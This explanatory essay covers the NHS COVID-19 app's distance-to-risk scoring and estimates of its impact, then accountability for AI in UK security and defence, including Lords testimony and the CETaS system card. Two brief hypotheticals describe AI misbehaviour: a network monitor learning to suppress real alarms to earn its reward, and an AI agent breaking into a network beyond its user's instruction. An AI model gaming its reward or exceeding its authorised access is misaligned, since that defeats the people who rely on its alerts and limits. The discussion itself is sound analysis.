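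The version built from known causes scored 0.82, and the four fitted versions scored between 0.54 and 0.76. A standard machine-learning model using each reading separately scored 0.5. This is good evidence that using the sequence of readings helps, but with only 45 encounters, the 95 per cent interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.70 to 0.94 by a standard approximation. On a second set of recordings, from Trinity College Dublin, the fitted versions did better than the one built from known causes. Lovett and colleagues did not recommend one approach over the other.

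Another limit of the test matters more for uncertainty. The model gave a range of likely distances for each moment. The MIT recordings included only the instructions, not the true distances, so nobody could check whether the model's 90 per cent ranges contained the true distance 90 per cent of the time. The AUC measures only whether the model put encounters in the right order.

By March 2021 the team had run field tests with up to 20 people in settings closer to everyday life: an outdoor barbecue, a pub, a bus, an office and a conference. In slides from that month, Briers reported an AUC of about 0.84 for distinguishing high-risk from medium-risk encounters, with generally better performance outdoors.

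### From a distance to an alert

The NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020) explains how the app turned distances into alerts. A phone listened for about 4 seconds every 3.6 minutes, so a 15-minute conversation gave it only four or five short samples. Google and Apple's software also shuffled the sets of readings within an encounter to protect anonymity, which must have removed some of the ordering a smoother relies on.

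When a user tested positive and agreed to share data, the app on each contact's phone added up the time the contact had spent near the user. It counted time within 1 metre in full and divided time further away by the square of the distance in metres, so 15 minutes at 2 metres scored the same as 3.75 minutes at 1 metre. The app then multiplied the day's total by a factor for how infectious the user was that day, and told the contact to isolate if the result crossed a threshold.

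In the May 2020 note on the first version of the app, Briers and colleagues set the threshold at 1.83. A 15-minute meeting at 2 metres scores 3.75, which they multiplied by an infectiousness factor of 0.49 for a meeting three days after symptoms began. In August, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that the estimates of infectiousness came from another country and were six months old.

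A simpler mistake had more effect. When the app launched nationally on 24 September 2020, its developers added infectiousness to the score. They should then have lowered the threshold from 900 to 180 (on a new scale) but did not, according to the government blog post *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge...* (2020). They corrected the mistake on 29 October, setting the threshold at 120 because the distance estimates had improved. For the five weeks before that, the app alerted fewer people than they intended. No test of the distance model could have found the mistake, because the threshold was applied after the model had run.

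The government announcement *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales* told the public that anyone the app now asked to isolate was "at high-risk". Wymant and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of those alerted later reported a positive test. The true share infected was probably higher, since some people never took a test. The 6 per cent figure is also close to the 6.9 per cent for close contacts that human tracers found. A risk of this size may have been a good reason to ask someone to stay at home, but users got the instruction without the probability.

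Briers had wanted the probability of infection, and in the May 2020 note he and his colleagues proposed calculating it from a score $r$ as $1 - \nu^{r}$, with the constant $\nu$ estimated from data on who later fell ill. The health service could then have let people out of isolation as their risk fell. Suppose a contact has a 20 per cent chance of infection, and four-fifths of infected people would have symptoms by a certain day. If the contact has none by then, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. A serious weakness of the formula was that it assumed every infected person eventually develops symptoms, so it would have cleared infected people who never developed any. Briers's slides show that the app's score was still a rule of thumb in March 2021. The team had built a full probability model but had not put it into use.

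### Cases and deaths averted

The app's privacy rules made its effect hard to measure. Kendall (2021) wrote in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that the other researchers on the *Nature* study had "very little data to work with". That study, by Wymant, Briers and others, estimated the effect in two ways.

The first estimate started with the app's alerts, which numbered about 1.7 million. Of these, 6 per cent went to people who later tested positive, so the app reached roughly 100,000 infected people. The researchers then estimated how early the alerts arrived and how well people isolated, and assumed that isolation prevented 61 per cent of transmission. They estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, more than the number of infected people it reached, because each prevented infection would have led to others.

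The second method compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app use. Areas with more users were more rural and less poor, and would probably have done better even without the app. To check for this, the researchers looked at cases before the launch, when the app could not have had any effect, and found that they were already associated with later app use. They then compared only neighbours with similar numbers of earlier cases, which removed the association. This method produced an estimate of 594,000 cases averted. For both methods, the researchers estimated deaths averted by multiplying cases averted by the share of patients who died at the time, about 1.5 per cent.

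Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, who did not include Briers, extended the first method to a full year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023). They could not repeat the comparison of areas because people were travelling more and immunity differed from place to place.

| Period | Method | Cases averted | Deaths averted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of December 2020 | Following the alerts | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) | Wymant and colleagues |
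| To end of December 2020 | Comparing areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) | Wymant and colleagues |
| To 24 September 2021 | Following the alerts | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) | Kendall and colleagues |

The range for comparing areas is a 95 per cent confidence interval, while the others show how the estimate changes with the assumptions. One assumption was how far people cut their risky contacts after an alert, which nobody had measured well. Kendall and colleagues assumed a cut of 60 per cent before the Delta variant and 40 per cent afterwards. They also estimated that the app prevented 44,000 hospital cases over the year.

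Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health at Newcastle, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the NHS COVID-19 app has been updated* that observational studies and modelling were not enough and that the app needed a clinical trial. Wymant and colleagues called the lack of an experiment their study's main limitation. Their higher estimate is too high if they did not fully adjust for differences between areas, and their lower estimate is too low if people kept their distance because they knew the app was running.

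Correcting the threshold mistake was something like an experiment. Afterwards, the app sent 2.9 times as many alerts per positive case, and its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. An estimate based on the number of alerts would have risen anyway, so only the comparison of areas really supports a larger effect, but a national lockdown began at about the same time. The app very likely prevented a large number of infections, though the size of the effect remains uncertain by a factor of several.

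### Applying this to security

Security bodies could copy much of this work, especially the field tests in ordinary places and the use of two methods with different weaknesses, but they would find it much harder to get the data. About 560,000 app users tested positive in the first three months, so researchers could see how often an alert came before a positive test. The Office for National Statistics was also running a survey to estimate how many people in the whole population had the virus, including those who never took a test through the health service, but security bodies have no similar survey to estimate the number of undetected spies.

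Even a simple claim about probabilities is hard to check with few confirmed cases. Suppose a supplier says that 90 per cent of its system's alarms are real, and investigators establish the truth about ten of them. If the true figure were 70 per cent, there would still be a 38 per cent chance that eight or more of the ten were real.

The app also had few users with a reason to deceive it. Many did not cooperate fully, since only between 71 and 88 per cent of active users had contact tracing switched on over the first year. But people put their phones in their pockets for ordinary reasons, and the model could allow for how often they did so. Lovett and colleagues found that it missed close encounters most often when someone was sitting with the phone in a pocket. Somebody who wanted to hide a meeting could sit that way every time, and the average rate of pocket use would no longer apply. Combining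 signs of identity has the same problem, because a likelihood ratio measured on ordinary strangers does not hold for an impostor who has copied the wanted man's fingerprint and practised his walk.

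## Who is responsible for AI in security work

If an identity check at a government building let in an impostor, an inquiry would have to decide who should have prevented it: the researchers who published the matching method, the company that turned it into a product, the contractor who installed it and chose how close a match had to be, or the guard who trusted the result. At the November 2017 hearing, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked Briers and Chris Hankin about several stages of this process, from publishing research to keeping a finished system secure.

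### Duties on researchers

At question 146, Lord Swinfen asked whether AI researchers should consider misuse before publishing and sometimes not publish at all. He also asked whether the government should be able to restrict access in exceptional cases, as it does with notices asking British media to hold back certain defence information. Briers said all AI researchers had an ethical responsibility to ensure that their work "does not lend itself to obvious misuse" and to offer mitigation where appropriate. He wanted principles and guidelines rather than fixed rules, with a separate judgment about each algorithm. He did not say who would make that judgment, or whether he would ever withhold a paper.

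He supported this with an analogy to 3D printers, whose designers perhaps did not foresee that somebody would print a weapon. He asked whether they should have considered it, and whether society should have kept the printers off the market despite the medical advances they could bring.

This is a good argument against banning a general technology because of one harmful use, but it helps less in deciding what to publish. A printer can make hearing aids as well as guns, so it resembles a general method for training neural networks. A program that breaks through one firewall is more like the file containing the gun's design. Defenders may need such a program to test their networks, but its author could keep it from everyone else without delaying any medical research. A program also spreads more easily than a printed gun, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and its author cannot recall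 it, while everyone who wants a printed gun needs a printer, material and some hours.

The analogy also leaves out the options between a ban and unrestricted release. A researcher can describe a weakness but hold back the working attack, or warn the software's maker first. Hankin said that some large companies paid people to report flaws privately, so that they could issue patches before the flaws became public, and that the research institute he led was willing to pass papers to the National Cyber Security Centre for checking before publication.

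How much researchers are responsible for depends largely on what counts as "obvious" misuse. The first designers of 3D printers may have had an excuse for not foreseeing printed guns, but Cody Wilson, an American gun activist, published plans for a printed pistol in 2013, so no printer company could call them unforeseeable by the time of the hearing. Briers told the committee, at question 149, that it was difficult to envisage what AI research would produce in five years' time and how people might misuse it. If researchers must prevent only the misuse that is obvious when they publish, much of the responsibility falls to whoever sells and operates the technology later.

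Lord Swinfen also asked about security vetting. Briers thought it almost certainly right for some applications but impractical for most of the research community. That is hard to dispute, since students and foreign companies do much of the research. Vetting would also miss part of the problem, because a trustworthy researcher can still publish something dangerous by mistake. When the chairman suggested that the Turing Institute might promote a common code of ethics, Briers said it could be part of the institute's agenda.

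The chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton (2026), has since supported restricting access, saying in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that "we must control access to the most capable models developed in the West". He was talking about keeping finished models from adversaries, which is a narrower aim than stopping researchers from publishing.

### What the law can cover

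Lord St John asked at question 149 whether the law was adequate for prosecuting people who used AI for criminal purposes. Hankin replied that the law "makes do and mends". He had led a government review of identity, and lawyers told the review that most prosecutions for identity theft used computer misuse or traditional fraud offences.

Briers saw benefits in the new data protection rules. He expected the duty to report breaches to push organisations to patch their systems, which would help prevent another WannaCry. He did not think the rules covered every misuse of AI, because nobody could list the misuses in advance. The law would therefore lag somewhat behind research, but he hoped that regular contact between law-makers and researchers could keep it level or even slightly ahead.

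Briers thought the Computer Misuse Act needed updating because technology had changed since 1990. The Act's age alone is a weak reason, because its basic offence, gaining access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, covers an intruder who uses an AI tool as well as one who types every command. The Act is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into a network after its user told it only to collect some data. The user did not know about the break-in, so the basic offence may not apply, and a court cannot convict the software. Hankin saw a different gap and wanted the Act to deal with drones and autonomous vehicles, where an attack on a computer has physical effects.

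A law can also come too early. The Data Protection Bill then before Parliament included a clause that would make it a crime to re-identify people in anonymised data. Hankin thought the clause was too far ahead of the technology. He said that punishing a researcher who had identified somebody by accident would be "a great miscarriage of justice".

### When a system fails

At question 151, Baroness Rock asked who should be responsible for securing AI systems over the long term, particularly safety-critical ones, and how long that responsibility should last. Briers answered that it "has to be a collaboration between academia, government and industry", and that they would face the problem for at least his lifetime. He wanted incentives for all three to work together.

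This is a reasonable account of who has to do the work. Companies build most of the systems, universities study how those systems fail, and government knows things about attackers that it cannot publish. But it leaves out who is accountable for a failure. After the impostor got in, the company could say it had tested the product as agreed, the contractor could say the ministry had approved the setting, and the ministry could say it had relied on experts.

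Sharing the work can even make a failure more likely. Suppose one careful checker finds 80 per cent of a system's faults. Three equally careful checkers, working independently, would together miss fewer than one fault in a hundred. But if each relaxes because two others are looking, and finds only 40 per cent, the three together miss about 22 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent that one careful checker would miss alone.

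Hankin was more specific, saying that responsibility ran along the whole supply chain, from vendors to users. Users had to operate a system as its makers intended and follow ordinary security practice. Vendors and the integrators who assemble the parts had to make it as resilient as possible. An inquiry could then examine what each was supposed to have done.

Each party can do its own job and the system can still fail. For example, a company might test its face matcher on clear photographs and a contractor might fit a camera that meets the specification, but rain on the lens could still spoil the pictures. Somebody also has to be responsible for how the parts work together, and for accepting whatever risk remains after testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a matrix setting out each party's level of involvement at each stage of a system's life, which should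 make gaps in responsibility easier to see in advance. The evidence for it is still thin. The paper reports trials of its framework on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing tool in a public agency, along with interviews with six experts.

### Learned malice and false information

Viscount Ridley asked whether a benign AI could become malicious. Briers thought it could, because a system built to imitate people might learn malice from them. He extrapolated from the biases that machine-learning systems already showed to a general AI, "if that ever appears". Hankin said only that time would tell.

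A hiring program that copies past managers' prejudices shows that software can learn something bad that nobody meant to teach it, but not that software can intend harm. A system can also do damage without imitating anyone. If a developer rewards a network monitor for having few open alarms, the monitor may learn to suppress real ones. In both cases the cause is the developer's choice of data or goal, which an agency that buys the finished product may never see.

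Briers was vaguer about false information. Lord Giddens raised the use of chatbots to interfere in politics at question 145, and faked video of President Obama at question 150. Both times Briers called for more research. He wanted to understand how "malicious actors are manipulating the information space", and to counter them by presenting facts in a way the public could understand and trust. He did not say who should do this or mention any duty on the platforms that distribute fakes. His approach also depends on people trusting whoever presents the facts, since a genuine recording published by a government will not persuade somebody who thinks the government faked it.

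### The system card

The committee did not ask Briers about human control of weapons or of intelligence decisions, and he did not address either. British institutions have since set out responsibilities for AI in national security and defence in much more detail, in documents he did not write.

Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald wrote the Turing Institute's framework for assuring AI from outside suppliers, which CETaS published in January 2024. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia between June and September 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One problem they identified was a lack of agreement on who should carry out each part of the assurance.

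They proposed a system card, a six-part document that records what an AI system does, how people have tested it and what risks remain.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Summary | The system's purpose, the staff who complete and review the card, and the main concerns |
| Mission and legal compliance | Permitted and prohibited uses, alternatives that do not use an algorithm, and the legal basis |
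| Supply chain | Who carried out each stage of development, a contact at each organisation, and the origin of the data, models and hardware |
| Performance and security | Accuracy in the intended setting, results of attack tests, and known weaknesses |
| Ethical considerations | Evidence on fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Iterative requirements | Staff training, monitoring after deployment, and dates for updates and reviews |

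The security body completes the card's part on mission and law by itself, and the supplier ideally helps with three of the other parts. If the body has no relationship with the supplier, it has to gather all the evidence alone. The card has to contain evidence as well as claims. One official complained that people could "just write down an opinion" on existing model cards, which describe a single model.

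The people who fill in the card should not also judge it. Interviewees wanted reviewers from several disciplines, and one suggested a board to advise a senior responsible officer. GCHQ already had a simpler process, in which its Bailo software stored model cards and each card needed both a technical and a policy review.

In the case of the impostor, a properly completed card would show who had tested the face matcher on poor photographs, or that nobody had. CETaS also recommended contracts that let the customer audit suppliers and oblige suppliers to report and fix faults. The contracts could require a saved copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred, because investigators might otherwise examine a version that the supplier had since changed.

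The framework does not fully settle who is accountable for the decision to use a system. Each supplier has a named contact to call if a system fails, but that person has not necessarily accepted any of the risk. Powell and Oswald warned that officials and boards might be reluctant to accept final accountability when no single person understood the whole system. They concluded that senior managers had to treat this risk like any other, but did not set an acceptable level of risk because it would vary with the use. Most interviewees did not consider independent oversight bodies essential, although internal assessors may be tempted to judge their own work too favourably.

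Powell and Oswald also recognised that assurance could become a rubber stamp and create false confidence. Their study could not show whether the card avoids this, because they applied the card only to hypothetical cases. CETaS added, in its entry in a government catalogue of assurance techniques, that the approach needed considerable expertise and relied on suppliers who might not want to share everything.

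### Accountability in the armed forces

In September 2025 the Turing Institute published a separate study of assurance for uncrewed military systems. The armed forces already had their own rules in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for every defence project that includes AI. Its central principle is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through whatever involvement suits the context. The ministry judges compliance by how a system does something rather than by what it does, so it does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

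The Ministry of Defence calls this work "a shared endeavour" with its suppliers, but it has also made particular people responsible for it. Each of its major organisations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that an expert panel has offered advice and criticism since 2021. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard said that the ministry required the same level of assurance from external systems as from its own.

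It is less clear how closely practice follows these rules. The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished. Teams that could not yet comply were expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Karner, Knack and colleagues interviewed one official in autumn 2025 who hoped that the government would eventually set the criteria, contractors would assure systems against them, and the government would then validate the results. This would divide duties clearly, which is necessary when so many companies are involved. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that 26 suppliers are under contract to provide AI decision support for a single army programme, Asgard.

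In June 2026 Knighton restated the policy that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", especially decisions about lethal force. In the same speech he announced a task force that would bring AI into operations quickly. The task force reports directly to him and can spend money without several layers of approval. One of its four projects involves drone swarms. Knighton argued that greater opportunities justified greater risks. The short chain of command makes it easier to identify who is answerable for a mistake, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice one.

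A person can also be accountable for a decision without being able to control it. An officer who has to approve 400 targets proposed by an AI system in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. The officer is accountable for all 400, but 72 seconds may be too short to discover that a building on the list has become a school.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite a case from the Iran war in which an AI algorithm reportedly identified a school as a target for an American strike, allegedly using outdated data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. This is an allegation about another country's forces, so it is weak evidence of how often British officers would make the same mistake. But British policy also relies on human judgment to prevent such errors, and naming an accountable person does not by itself give that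 person the time or information to prevent them.

Cole and Wilkinson also worry about Britain's dependence on American technology, and mention fears in Westminster of a "kill switch". A British commander could be accountable for a system that a foreign supplier can withdraw. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. The ministry could reply that its directive already binds every AI project. But its own officers oversee compliance, and the directive allows for teams that do not yet meet it. Unless the ministry publishes more, outsiders have little way to tell which systems comply and which are in use with only a plan to comply later.
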